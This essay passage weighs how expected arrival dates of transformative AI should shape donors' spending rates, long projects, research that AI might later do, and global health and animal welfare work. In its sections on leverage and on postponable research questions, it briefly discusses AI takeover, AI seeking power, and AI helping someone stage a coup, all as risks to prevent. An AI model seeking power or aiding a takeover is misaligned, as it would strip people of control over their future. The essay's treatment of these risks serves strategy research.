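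Newer models replace the donor's money with an AI company's computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the company takes computing power from its customers to give safety research a constant share of just under 15%, the risk falls to about 58%. Starting with more than a third and then reducing the share lowers the risk much further. Early safety work takes less away from customers, because the company has fewer computers and weaker AI models to offer them, and it protects those customers through most of the dangerous period.

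*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains why it is not always best for a company to spend on safety as early as possible. Stronger AI can make safety research more productive, and newer findings have less time to go out of date. But delayed research can't protect anyone from dangers that arise while the company waits. Both papers study companies that can move computers to safety work immediately. A donor who has to hire people first has more reason to start early.

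### The 2022 inputs today

Cook and Corlouer assumed their funder had $4 billion, about 15% of the money they thought effective altruists had. More than half of that total was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared within weeks of publication. Their assumption that capital was growing by about 20% a year also relied on his fortune. Without it, the same method would have put the funder's capital at a little over $2 billion, and the model would have favoured slower spending.

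The budget is now far larger. In his discussion with Asterisk, Berger put charitable assets from AI at perhaps $400 billion. If 15% of that went to AI safety, the funder would have $60 billion. A richer funder should spend a larger share, and so should one who expects transformative AI sooner. Ord's median is 12 years away, which falls between the table's 2030 case (8 years away) and its 2040 case (18 years away). For medium difficulty, that suggests a spending rate between 12% and 30%. The AI Futures Project's dates are much closer than any the table covers, so a funder who accepts them should probably spend more than 30%.

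But 35% of $60 billion is $21 billion a year, about 20 times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to technical AI safety in 2026. With the model's exponent, 21 times as much money buys only about two and a half times as much research in a year. Much of the new wealth also can't be sold before 2027, while the funder in the model can spend any of its money at any time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* predicts that if AI research is automated soon, the safety community will be fairly rich but unable to spend most of its money effectively in time.

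The 2022 results still support spending quickly, but a percentage of assets to spend is no longer a useful target for AI safety. When staff and good projects are scarce, a funder should first spend on whatever lets it spend more next year, such as training grantmakers and starting organisations.

### Could money do more during the transition?

In Cook and Corlouer's model, money left over after AGI is worth nothing to the funder, and Dickens's recent model treats the singularity as the end of giving. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a discussion of early-stage research, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson dispute that AGI is a deadline for giving. They argue that a large donor could plausibly earn 10 to 100 times her money from AI investments and should spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, the period when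 AI rapidly improves AI.

They expect that by then, AI workers could do the work charities now struggle to hire people for. A donor could direct thousands of them to work on defences against engineered diseases or neglected questions in philosophy. Large institutions would adapt slowly, leaving cost-effective opportunities for anyone who moved faster.

The two-period example can include such returns. If savings grow *G*-fold when AI arrives and by only 5% when it doesn't, AI becomes a reason to save once v√G is greater than √1.05. This means *v* must be above about 0.32 with tenfold returns, or about 0.10 with hundredfold returns. MacAskill and Davidson's case for saving could therefore hold even if a given sum did much less good during the transition than it does today.

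In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, written for the newsletter of the grantmaking platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) mainly disputes whether *v* would stay that high. She argues that other donors who expect powerful AI already own AI shares, so their money will grow as fast as that of a donor who waits. She imagines a donor whose $1 billion would make up half of this year's giving. If AI wealth grows tenfold, the donor has $10 billion, but the others may be giving $1 trillion a year. The donor's share of the total would then fall from a half to about a hundredth, and their influence would fall with it if influence depends on that share.

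According to Carol N, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. She estimates 30% to 50%. New organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and she thinks giving now creates better places to give later. She also worries that people who wait for AI to run their foundations will have lost control by the time AI is able to run them. Mowshowitz, quoted in the replies, expects that by then either humanity will already have lost, or money will be plentiful and the best chances to influence events will have passed.

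The two sides also have different goals for the money. As Carol N explains in a reply, MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in how good they are. Someone who wants to improve those futures may find more to do during the transition, but those who mainly want humanity to survive need much of the work finished before it.

MacAskill and Davidson raise several objections to their own view. New money could crowd out a patient donor's, a sudden influx of it could attract frauds, and donors' values may change while they wait. A donor could guard against a change in values by irrevocably giving the fund to an independent foundation with a fixed constitution. MacAskill worries more that giving well on a huge scale may take years of trial and error that no amount of AI thinking can shorten. They consider the case for waiting much weaker for small donors.

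The returns are doubtful too, since a hundredfold gain is possible only if the market has badly underpriced AI. A donor can keep some AI shares for the transition and still build the organisations that would use the money before it arrives.

### What is a better forecast worth?

Donors could also pay for research on when AI will arrive. Cook (2022) used the 2022 model to estimate how much they would gain from this research in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. He used two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039, and calculated how much better a funder would do after switching from a plan based on the wrong forecast to one based on the right one.

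By his summary, a funder who was nearly certain of the later date would gain 40% from learning that the earlier one was right, and a funder who made the opposite mistake would gain 20% from being corrected. In the body of the article, however, the larger gains go to people who wrongly expect AGI soon, because they have spent money that could have grown, so it is unclear which mistake does more harm. The gains are of the same order as those from switching from 2022 spending to the best plan, so large errors in the date are worth correcting.

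Small corrections to a funder's AI forecast bring little benefit. Cook found almost none when the funder's confidence in the early forecast changed by less than ten percentage points, or moved between 40% and 60%. The two-period example shows a similar pattern. If money will be useless after AI arrives, a donor who ignores a 20% chance of its arrival loses 0.6% of the good she could have done, and one who ignores a 50% chance loses about 5%.

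A funder who waits for experts to agree on the date may have no time left to use their answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that several independent methods now give earlier dates and a narrower range than before, and advises treating this as a real signal. But it also warns that experts may go on disagreeing until events prove one side right.

For many donors, a better estimate of *v* would be more useful than a better estimate of when AI will arrive. The donor who faces a 50% chance of AI and assumes that money will be useless afterwards spends 79% of her budget at once. If money would instead do twice as much good, she loses about 13% of what she could have achieved, more than twice the loss from ignoring AI's arrival in the earlier example. The clinic director's donors might therefore learn more by asking what her patients would still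 need after the transition, and who else would pay for it, than by following forecasts of when it will begin.

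## Which long projects and research questions are worth starting now?

A donor can revise a spending plan each year, but a doctorate or a new organisation takes years to produce most of its benefit, and transformative AI may arrive before then. Researchers have another reason to hesitate, because AI may soon be able to answer their questions much faster than they can.

### A book that takes five years

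When Ord was deciding whether to write *The Precipice*, he worried that AGI was too close for a book to matter, and after it came out he thought there was no time for another. In his essay for Forethought, he concludes that he gave this worry too much weight. A book needs about five years to have an effect, since the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication, and then wait at least another year for readers to act on it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Even if a book that comes too late is worthless, that risk lowers the expected value of a new one by only about 20%.

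A project that loses a fifth of its value is often still better than the alternatives, because someone's best option can easily be several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it in about half of cases.

The same calculation works with shorter forecasts. If *q*₁ and *q*₅ are the chances that AI arrives within one year and within five, a five-year project is better than a one-year project only if it would do more than (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₅) times as much good were both finished before AI arrived.

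| Forecast | AI within one year | AI within five years | How many times as good the five-year project must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | about 3% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | 10% | 50% to 63% | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 35% chance every year | 35% | 88% | 5.6 |

The last row uses the low end of the AI Futures Project's November forecasts and applies the same chance to every later year. That probably overstates the risk, since most forecasts have a long tail of late dates. A book three times as good as its author's best one-year project is worth writing under the first two forecasts but not the third. At the high end of the November range, 65% a year, the book would have to be about 67 times as good to be worth writing.

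Ord thinks some slow projects are good enough to pass most of these tests. In a July interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he said that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this matters little if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative.

Ord's examples come largely from his own circle. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give away much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe told him about a new field called AI governance, Ord didn't know what he meant. Hundreds of people now work in it, and governments compete for their advice. Other slow work on his list includes foundational research, a doctorate, a major career change, training promising students, and rising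 within a government or a large organisation.

These examples are all successes, so they show that a slow project can do a great deal of good, but not how often slow projects do. Many people must have founded organisations that nobody joined. Someone choosing a project should multiply the value of the success they hope for by the chance of achieving it before comparing the project with quicker work.

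### What the 80% leaves out

In Ord's calculation, a book is worthless if AI arrives before it takes effect and fully valuable if AI arrives even a day after. That is roughly right for a book meant to change how people handle AI, which has to reach them before the transition. But it overstates the value of a project that does a little good every year. Suppose an organisation takes five years to set up and then does the same amount of good each year for ten years. If AI has a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in any five-year period, and its arrival ends the benefits, the organisation's expected value is about 63% of what it would be without AI.

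Projects that depend on growth can lose even more. An organisation that grows at a constant rate from 10 members to 10,000 in 17 years has only about 76 members after five years. Ord cites this kind of compounding as one of the main reasons slow projects can do so much good, but most of the good comes at the end, when AI is most likely to have arrived.

In other ways the sum is too harsh, because a project that finishes late may still be useful. In Wiblin's interview, Ord compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but still lack the relationships, trust and practical experience that a senior job requires. He guesses it would need six months to 20 years to catch up, depending on the job. A civil servant who has spent ten years earning ministers' trust might therefore be most useful during the transition. If a late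 project still does half as much good, a 50% chance of being late reduces its expected value by only a quarter.

Some long projects also produce something useful along the way. A doctoral student may publish a good paper in her second year and leave to work on an urgent problem in her third. A half-written book helps almost nobody, so an author who fears that transformative AI will come early could publish the main argument as an essay first and write the book afterwards.

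### Reasons to prefer quick work

Ord gives two reasons to favour work that produces results quickly. Long projects may finish too late, and AI safety and governance have fewer people now than they probably will later, so each additional person makes more difference now. He thinks the second reason sometimes matters more. Suppose a book would do twice as much good as the same hours of safety work would on average over the next five years, but a 1 in 5 chance of being late reduces that to 1.6 times. If an hour of safety work this year does twice as much good as that average, the writer should do safety work now instead.

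The other reason is that society is least prepared for AI that comes soon. People should hedge by putting more effort into preparing for early arrival than the probabilities alone would justify. Ord thinks governments and universities hedge far too little. The AI safety community already does a lot of this, and may have gone beyond hedging to betting on an early date.

He compares the problem to living near a volcano when some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. Earthworks to divert the lava would take more than a year to build, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if it makes only that plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, the town will have wasted time it could have spent on the earthworks.

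Ord wants the AI safety community to prepare for every plausible arrival date of transformative AI, while individuals specialise. He thinks someone who can achieve something now should carry on, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to an influential position shouldn't give it up because AI might come first. He also warns people against choosing whatever they would regret least. A person who spends four years on a project that AI makes useless will feel foolish, but it may still have been the best choice given what they knew when they started.

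A long project also has to suit the world it will finish in. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have had at least one more president, other companies may lead the AI industry, and high unemployment may have changed what voters want from politicians. China may make its own advanced chips by then, partly because American export controls gave it a reason to learn how. Ord therefore recommends being less enthusiastic about plans that depend on today's companies and politicians, and more open to plans that would fail today. For example, he thinks starting a European alternative to the leading American AI projects would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

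### When does work on AI have the most influence?

The choice between preparing for an early or a late arrival of AI depends partly on the chance of finishing in time, but people may also be able to do more good in one case than in the other. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, another version of a January 2026 note quoted in the last section, defines leverage as the good a given effort would do if AI arrived at a particular time. To decide which date to prepare for, people should multiply each date's leverage by its probability and compare the results.

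Forethought's researchers argue that preventing an AI takeover is only as valuable as the future it saves. They therefore estimated how good the future would be without a takeover if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They were responding to many people's belief that preparing for early automation has more leverage, because few people are doing it and the risk of takeover is higher.

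Two researchers each rated the future on a scale where an AI takeover is 0 and the best achievable future is 1, by estimating four probabilities and multiplying them. One of them got 0.27 for 2035. She gave an 80% chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power, in which fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources, and a 96% chance of avoiding other catastrophes. She then gave a 65% chance that enough people with good values would have power, and a 55% chance that they would avoid both settling on mistaken values and failing to bargain with people who had different ones.

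| AI research fully automated by the end of | First researcher | Second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Both researchers found the middle date, 2035, best. If AI arrives very early, it probably also improves very fast, which makes it easier for a small group to seize power. If it arrives late, authoritarian governments are more likely to control it. The first researcher's figure for 2045 seems to be a mistake, because her four probabilities multiply to about 0.16, but 2035 is still best after correcting it.

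By these estimates, the future is 29% to 54% better if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case therefore does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 case. Funders probably can't, because they would have too little time to spend their money well. The note concludes that efforts to prevent a takeover have the most leverage if AI is 2 to 10 years away, and that direct work is best aimed at the early end of that range and funding at the late end.

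It suggests that people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should probably focus on the possibility that transformative AI is more than ten years away. Their work is wasted if AI takes over, and a takeover seems less likely if society has longer to prepare.

The probability of each arrival date can easily reverse these conclusions. Suppose a safety researcher could reduce the risk by 1.5 percentage points if AI came in 2027 and by 1 point if it came in 2035. On the first researcher's figures, her work would do about 17% more good in the 2027 case. But if she thinks 2035 is twice as likely, she should prepare for 2035.

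The numbers deserve little weight. The researchers admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made the early date look best. Their main point is that people should consider how good the future would be as well as how much they can reduce the risk.

Their examples of suitable work are consistent with Ord's. Outreach to school and university students, support for politicians in junior posts, and building an AI safety community in China are worth more if AI comes late. Detailed plans for using today's safety techniques are worth more if it comes early. The note adds that early-date work is a safer choice because researchers who prepare for an early date can turn to other problems if AI comes late. But people who put off slow work can't recover the lost years.

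### Which research questions can wait?

A researcher may have a reason to postpone a study even with enough time to finish it. The 2026 post *Which questions can't we punt?* considers AI strategy research, which covers how AI will change the world and how governments, companies and others should respond. The post recommends punting, or leaving for later, many questions that researchers now consider important.

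The post argues that there are more open questions than researchers can answer today, but that AI and growing public interest should eventually give the world far more capacity for this work. Its guess is that capacity will reach 100 times today's level in about 5 years, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years. After that, a paper written in 2026 may add almost nothing to what AI can work out. It would still be valuable if somebody needed it before then, or if it helped AI do better research.

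Ord's 2014 point about nearsightedness was that researchers who wait will see the problem more clearly. They will also have much more help.

The post groups the questions worth answering now into five kinds:

- **The early period:** how AI and its industry will develop, and which institutions will keep working.
- **Early dangers:** whether AI could seek power before it is superintelligent, whether anyone could use it for a coup or a biological attack, and which checks on power will fail.
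- **What later periods will need:** which early decisions will be hard to reverse, and how to tell that events are going well.
- **Ways to influence events:** which uses of AI to speed up, and how to protect people's ability to find out what is true.
- **Basic concepts:** what kinds of things AI systems are, and how to describe the risks they pose.

Basic concepts rarely help anyone make a decision this year. The post's reason for prioritizing them anyway is that AI may learn to do research within an existing set of concepts before it learns to invent better ones. If so, people who improve the concepts now will also improve the research AI does later.

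The post recommends postponing questions about later-stage problems unless there is a reason to study them now. It applies this rule within fields rather than dropping whole fields.

| Field | Worth some work now | Better left until later |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for weaker AI systems that could lead to better rules later | A legal system for living with superintelligent AI |
| AI safety | Making AI trustworthy enough to help with harder problems | Plans that assume superintelligence appears in a world much like today's |
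| Coups | Preventing those that are possible soon, and building coalitions against later ones | Detailed defences against coups that require much stronger AI |
| Space | Basic concepts and a rough survey of the problem | How to divide up galaxies |
| Deals with AI systems | Whether AI will be able to make deals before people need them | Exactly which goals would lead a hostile AI to accept a deal |
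| AI welfare | When AI systems might start to matter morally, and cheap precautions | How companies should respond to each kind of statement an AI makes about its own feelings |
| Acausal trade (cooperation between agents who cannot communicate) | Basic concepts, and whether it could matter early | Detailed arguments about what it requires |

The post suggests spending a little time on a rough answer even to a question that can wait, in case the decision to wait is wrong. It also makes an exception for research into when a problem will arise, because nobody can tell whether a question can wait without some idea of that timing.

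Readers suggested other exceptions. One argued that researchers who have done some of the work themselves will be better at getting AI to do it, just as a manager finds it easier to hire for a job she understands. The same reader thought early work on AI welfare could stop companies from adopting bad norms that later research would struggle to change, and wondered whether strategy researchers should stop doing strategy and concentrate on handing it over to AI safely.

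AI may also be able to answer some questions that people should still answer themselves. *What would adults in the room know about AI risk*, which grew out of a discussion led by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, separates what AI can safely and competently work out from what humans ought to decide. For example, an AI could compare ways of sharing the economic benefits of AI, but people might reasonably insist on choosing one themselves.

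### How much should the prospect of AI help reduce today's research?

Ord accepted that future help from AI is a good reason to postpone some research, but thought the post gave it too much weight, since nobody can be sure the help will come in time. Ord imagined a question with a 50% chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on it before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that AI will do almost none. Today's work is worth less than 1% of what it would otherwise be worth in the first case and keeps its full value in the second, so on average it keeps about half.

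With *q* as the chance that AI does the work in time, today's research keeps a share of its value equal to

(1 − *q*) + 0.01*q*

This is about 51% if *q* is 50%, and about 11% if *q* is 90%. Ord points out that the best topic in one category is quite often more than twice as good as the best topic in another. So a 50% chance that AI will do the work is often not enough reason to change topics, but a 90% chance is a strong reason.

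He then asked how a whole research community should divide its time. Suppose returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of the work on a question adds the same value. An extra hour on a question that has already received *w* hours is then worth an amount proportional to 1/*w*, or roughly to (1 − *q*)/*w* if AI might do the work anyway. The community does the most good when an extra hour is worth the same on every question, so *w* should be proportional to 1 − *q*.

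Suppose a community has 160 weeks to divide among three equally important questions. AI will certainly not answer the first in time, has a 50% chance of answering the second, and has a 90% chance of answering the third. The community should spend 100 weeks on the first, 50 on the second and 10 on the third. Ord concluded that questions AI is likely to answer deserve more than the small amount of work the post had suggested, especially if they are unusually important.

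He acknowledged that his two cases were extreme and that he didn't know how best to relax the assumption. One way is to add a case in between, so that AI is equally likely to do no work on a question, three times as much as people have done, or 100 times as much. With logarithmic returns, an extra hour of human work keeps all its value in the first case, a quarter in the second and about 1% in the third. The average is 42%, which still leaves a good reason to do some of the work now.

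Cotton-Barratt, who had earlier written with Ord about takeoff speeds, defended the post. He agreed with the mathematics but doubted that a simple discount was the right way to think about the problem. He argued that early research on a question matters mainly if AI does not help in time, so researchers should ask how much they could achieve in that situation. He thought futures without timely help looked considerably worse, but wasn't sure whether people could do more or less good in them.

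The value of doing research now could depend heavily on how useful it would be if AI help fails to arrive. If AI has a 90% chance of doing the work, but research is three times as useful when it doesn't, today's work keeps about 30% of its value instead of 10%. If research is only a third as useful in that case, today's work keeps about 3%. Cotton-Barratt added that the best use of people's time might be making that help more likely to arrive.

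Ord agreed with both points. He thought the first was easier to apply after starting a project than when choosing between projects, because the researcher can then write for readers who have no AI to advise them.

They still disagreed about how confident anyone can be that AI will do the work. Ord found it hard to go above 90% confidence for most questions and gave several reasons the help might not arrive. The company with the best AI might not share it with outside researchers. People might need the answer earlier than expected, since new ideas take time to spread. AI might also become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy.

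Cotton-Barratt thought confidence above 90% was often reasonable. If AI transforms technology, some tasks will become very easy long before others become possible. He compared this to people before the industrial revolution predicting that humanity would be much better at thinking about space strategy by the time anyone went to the Moon. He also expected people to build AI tools for strategy research because the idea is obvious and many people will want them.

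This seemingly small disagreement affects how much work a question should get. A question that AI has a 97% chance of answering should get only about a third as much work as one with a 90% chance. METR's disappointment with AI-designed evaluations gives some support to Ord's worry about uneven abilities. But today's systems designed those evaluations, and the post's central guess gives AI about five more years to improve.

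Cotton-Barratt's Moon example works best for problems that nobody will face until late in the transition, such as dividing up galaxies. Ord's doubts matter more when the AI that could answer a question might also create the danger the question is about. For example, a company's AI could become able to help someone seize power before anyone has asked it how to prevent a coup.

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, doubts that ordinary research will be enough even if people start now. He lists problems that would remain even if AI were aligned, including permanent mass unemployment, the welfare of AI systems and rule by malevolent people, and says nobody is close to solving them. If human researchers are too slow and AI help comes too late, the remaining option is to slow AI down. If AI is close, Dickens thinks a pause is the best answer he knows of.

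### Work that more thinking can't speed up

Strategy research is unusually easy to postpone because it is almost entirely thinking. One reader of the post objected that other preparations take time however much intelligence is available, and gave biological monitoring and defences as the clearest example. A thousand copies of an AI could study a hundred policy options in an afternoon, but they would still have to wait for hospitals to collect next year's samples.

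Suppose a network for detecting new diseases takes four years to build, AI will be able to design a much better one five years from now, and engineered diseases will become a serious danger six years from now. If the builders wait for the better design, they will finish three years late. Even if the new design halves the building time, they will finish a year late. They should start now with a worse design and improve it as AI improves.

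Experience since COVID-19 suggests that money alone doesn't fix disease monitoring quickly. Helena, an organisation that works on global problems, says monitoring remains fragmented despite unprecedented investment. Clinics usually notice an outbreak only after many people are ill. Genetic monitoring has expanded rapidly, but it covers some places much better than others and often looks for one pathogen at a time. Some of these gaps may reflect poor planning, which AI could improve, but separate organisations would still have to agree to share their data.

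The post allows that some long projects may be worth starting now. It leaves open whether AI will make biological attacks a serious danger in the early period, but accepts that people may need to start building some defences before then. It also warns that coalitions formed early may keep their influence for years, since not everyone will quickly start taking advice from AI. Anyone who wants a coalition in place when AI becomes powerful has to start building it beforehand.

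AI treaties need early thinking and a long lead time. The United States and China would each want proof that the other was keeping its promises. Ord notes that many people who call such verification impossible have spent less than a day on the problem. During the Cold War, the Americans and the Soviets eventually found that they could prove they had scrapped bombers by sawing them in half and leaving the pieces where spy planes would see them. Ord's suggestions for AI include physical inspections, matched reductions in computing power, and chips that report their location. Later AI might invent better methods, but if a treaty relies on special chips, companies will have to design, make and install them before the treaty can work.

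A project that combines slow work with thinking can start with the slow work. People building a disease-monitoring network could begin by training staff, choosing sites for testing sewage and negotiating agreements with hospitals, and leave the most advanced software for finding unusual patterns until AI can write it. They should also store samples from the start, so that an AI in 2032 could search samples from 2027 for a disease that nobody had recognised at the time.

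## Which animal welfare and global health projects keep their value?

An insecticide-treated mosquito net protects a family from the night they hang it and wears out after about three years. A new hospital might take five years to open and then treat patients for twenty. If transformative AI arrives in four years, a net hung today will already have provided all its protection, while a hospital started today will not yet have treated any patients.

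Some projects, like the net, do most of their good before the transition. Others have effects that last through it, or produce something people will need during it. The rest are likely to lose their value, either because AI will do the same work better or because the conditions they rely on will disappear.

### Projects that pay off early

The illustrative table below assumes that transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in any year, that a project does the same good every day it runs, and that its benefits stop when AI arrives. Each figure is the average share of the planned benefits that people or animals would receive.

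| Project | 20% chance of AI within five years (Ord) | 35% chance every year |
|---|---|---|
| Net hung today, lasting three years | 94% | 56% |
| Net hung in two years | 86% | 24% |
| Farm reform won in four years, lasting ten | 67% | 4% |
| Hospital opening in five years, lasting twenty | 53% | 1% |

Speed makes only a modest difference under Ord's forecast, so a hospital that does twice as much good per dollar as nets is still the better choice. Under the other forecast, which extends the low end of the AI Futures Project's November numbers, the hospital would have to do about 40 times as much good per dollar as nets to be the better choice.

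The table understates how well bed nets keep their value. A net keeps killing mosquitoes whatever AI companies release, so it loses its value early only if malaria disappears or the people who sleep under it die of something else. Making today's nets redundant would require inventing a replacement, testing it and getting it to remote villages within three years, which is faster than even Amodei expects. Extinction is the bigger threat, because funders count much of a net's benefit in years of life, and a child saved in 2027 gains only three years if AI kills everyone in 2030.

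A net's three years begin only when a family hangs it. Some of the 92 million nets that GiveWell recently paid for may not be hung until 2029. Under the 35% forecast, a two-year delay cuts a net's expected benefit by more than half.

The Shrimp Welfare Project gives shrimp producers stunners, machines that make the animals unconscious before slaughter. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* gives this as an example of quick work, because the producer can make the change without waiting for anyone else. By contrast, a company that promises to sell slower-growing chickens may have to wait for its suppliers, who have to wait for the firms that breed the birds.

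*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* (Harris, 2025) lists six possible responses: pursuing quick reforms, predicting what AI will change and preparing for it, building capacity, getting AI developers to care about animals, protecting AI systems that might be sentient, and working on AI safety for all sentient beings. Harris leaves open which is best and rejects only carrying on as before. Advocates who choose quick reforms can't simply keep pressing companies to improve conditions for farmed animals as they do now, because many of these corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference.

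Harris is also least optimistic about quick reforms. If advocates concentrate on them, the world is less likely to abandon factory farming before transformative AI arrives, and Harris thinks ending it by then would matter far more in the long run than reducing suffering over the next few years.

### How long does a cage-free promise last?

Corporate campaigns receive a large share of the money in animal advocacy, so it matters how long companies will keep their promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens. In 2025 the advocacy group Anima International commissioned a short review of how very advanced AI would affect work like this. Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West, who both think mostly about AI and know less about animal advocacy, spent two or three days on it.

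Vaintrob and West expect AI to cause a "paradigm shift", after which most assumptions about how the world works will be wrong. They think that by 2035 little will be as it is today, although AI progress could still stall. A cage-free campaign works because a company has customers and a reputation to protect. After the shift, McDonald's, cages and eggs might no longer exist. They therefore count a campaign's benefits up to the shift and treat later ones as worth roughly nothing, unless someone can give a specific reason why those benefits would survive.

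Some advocates answer that future farms could hold so many animals that even a tiny chance of helping them is worth a lot. Vaintrob and West reject this because they think an action taken today could just as easily do harm in a future nobody can picture.

One estimate of Anima International's work in Poland had commitments staying relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West's rough allowance for AI, which they don't strongly endorse, reduces the median to nine. As a very simple rule, they suggest ignoring everything after ten years.

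One reader thought zero was too low and sketched six futures for 2050. In three of them, McDonald's cage-free policy no longer matters because humans have become digital minds, eat different food or no longer want McDonald's. In the other three, transformative AI never arrives, AI turns out to be about as important as the internet, or AI changes nearly everything except the demand for cheap, familiar food. The reader saw no reason for McDonald's to drop the policy just because it had replaced its staff with machines.

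The reply was that companies already feel justified in abandoning cage-free promises when egg prices rise by 40%, and they could justify it much more easily if the whole economy were in upheaval. If restaurants could run without people, there would probably also be a more profitable alternative to cages, possibly a crueller one. Another reader added that if AI makes shoppers rich enough, they might pay for cage-free eggs anyway, and the promises would then make no difference.

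The disagreement matters even if a reform has only a modest chance of surviving the shift. Suppose a campaign changes farms in year 4, and the reform would last until year 37 without the shift. If the shift comes in year 10 and nothing after it counts, the campaign keeps 6 of its 33 years of benefit, or 18%. If the reform has a 30% chance of surviving and still mattering, the campaign keeps 43%. A campaign that would otherwise do three times as much good as a quicker alternative is the better choice at 43% but not at 18%.

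Vaintrob and West still concluded that the field should not yet change radically. They found few concrete projects to fund, and many ideas for combining AI and animal work had received less than a month of research in total across the field. They recommended heavily discounting slow work, using AI in ordinary campaigns, raising money from people who have invested in AI, and building flexible capacity. They advised against building a mass movement around AI and animals. They were sceptical of campaigns against precision livestock farming (the use of cameras, sensors and software to manage animals) because new regulations would take years.

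### What might last through the transition

The two reviewers, Vaintrob and West, thought the most promising way to have a lasting effect was to stop bad rules from becoming permanent. For example, the American government buys surplus farm products, so farmers can earn money from animals that nobody wants to eat. A law like this might keep meat farming going even if AI made it pointless. Similarly, American ports still pay some dock workers whose jobs machines have taken, because their union negotiated the payments. But the reviewers knew of no concrete opportunity to prevent such a rule, and recommended looking for one before spending much money.

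They had mixed feelings about teaching AI systems to care about animals. Developers may train future systems in a completely different way, and specific values could backfire. For example, an AI with firm views on how to treat farmed hens might keep hen farming going in a world that would otherwise have ended it. They preferred teaching more general values.

They advised focusing less on farms when planning for the long run. They expect some technology to replace farmed animals, as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. People are more likely to keep wild animals for sentimental reasons, so most of the remaining animal suffering could be in the wild.

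That would make the research that Wild Animal Initiative funds more important, although its plans assume slow progress. Its strategy director expects the field to need about 20 years before officials take its findings seriously. If transformative AI takes longer than that to arrive, building an academic field is clearly worthwhile. If it arrives sooner, AI might solve in a few years problems that would have taken scientists 50 to 100 years, and building a community that lasts for generations matters less. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 12 years away, so on his forecast it is more likely to arrive within those 20 years than after them.

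The strategy director still wants to build the field, because five hundred scientists with ten AI assistants each would probably achieve more than fifty with ten each, and because the subject needs to be respectable before anyone proposes to act on it. An organisation that exists to build a field has some incentive to reach this conclusion, but the argument about respectability is good, because AI can't give a subject a history of serious work.

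Early AI would also change which studies are worth doing. Work on theory and computer models will probably speed up first. AI can't yet take blood from wild animals and run the experiments that show whether a chemical in it reliably indicates suffering. The organisation therefore leans towards physiology and collecting data, which later AI could analyse. It also sees a stronger case for talking to the public now. Conservationists and animal rights groups mostly want people to leave nature alone. Their disagreement with people who want to reduce suffering in the wild will become urgent once AI makes it possible to intervene.

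### Would cheap cultivated meat end factory farming?

Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells in steel tanks. If AI makes it as good as ordinary meat and cheaper, factory farming might collapse without more campaigning. Animal advocates doubt this much more than people who work on AI do.

*The future will be weirder than that* (2026) presents the optimistic view in its strongest form. It argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence transforms everything, and that no plausible future has both transformative AI and factory farming. Some AI safety researchers go further and expect biological humans to disappear or survive only as a small minority, like the Amish today, in which case factory farming would end because few or no people would be left to eat meat.

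*Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* (2026) considers a world in which AI can do expert work but governments and shoppers still behave much as they do now. Someone would still have to apply AI to the problem, and five other conditions would have to be met in time. The article gives example odds of 95% for solving the science, 85% for affordable manufacturing, 50% for regulators moving faster, 40% for political opposition easing and 70% for consumer acceptance. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance that all five conditions are met.

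The multiplication treats each step as a single independent attempt. As one reader pointed out, parliaments can pass a ban and later repeal it. If the three social steps each have a 90% chance of succeeding eventually, the overall chance rises to 59%. Farms may therefore be unlikely to close within a few years but still have a good chance of closing within a few decades, though the animals alive in the meantime would not benefit.

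There is good evidence that law is now an obstacle to cultivated meat. Moulange and McAuliffe (2026), in *AI and Cultivated Meat*, count eight American states that have banned its sale, and about a fifth of Americans live in states that ban its sale or production. Italy and Hungary have bans too. In the European Union, four countries with more than 35% of the population can block approval of a product, and abstentions count as votes against. In 2024 Italy, France and Austria, with about 30% of the population, wrote a joint note of concern that 11 other countries supported. One reader calculated that those three plus Hungary and Romania would be enough to block approval.

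Regulators are slow even where politicians are not hostile. When company leaders at a 2026 conference had to choose between fast approval, a huge bioreactor and much cheaper nutrients for their cells, most chose fast approval. Moulange and McAuliffe guess that today's kind of AI could cut 6 to 12 months from a two-and-a-half-year approval process.

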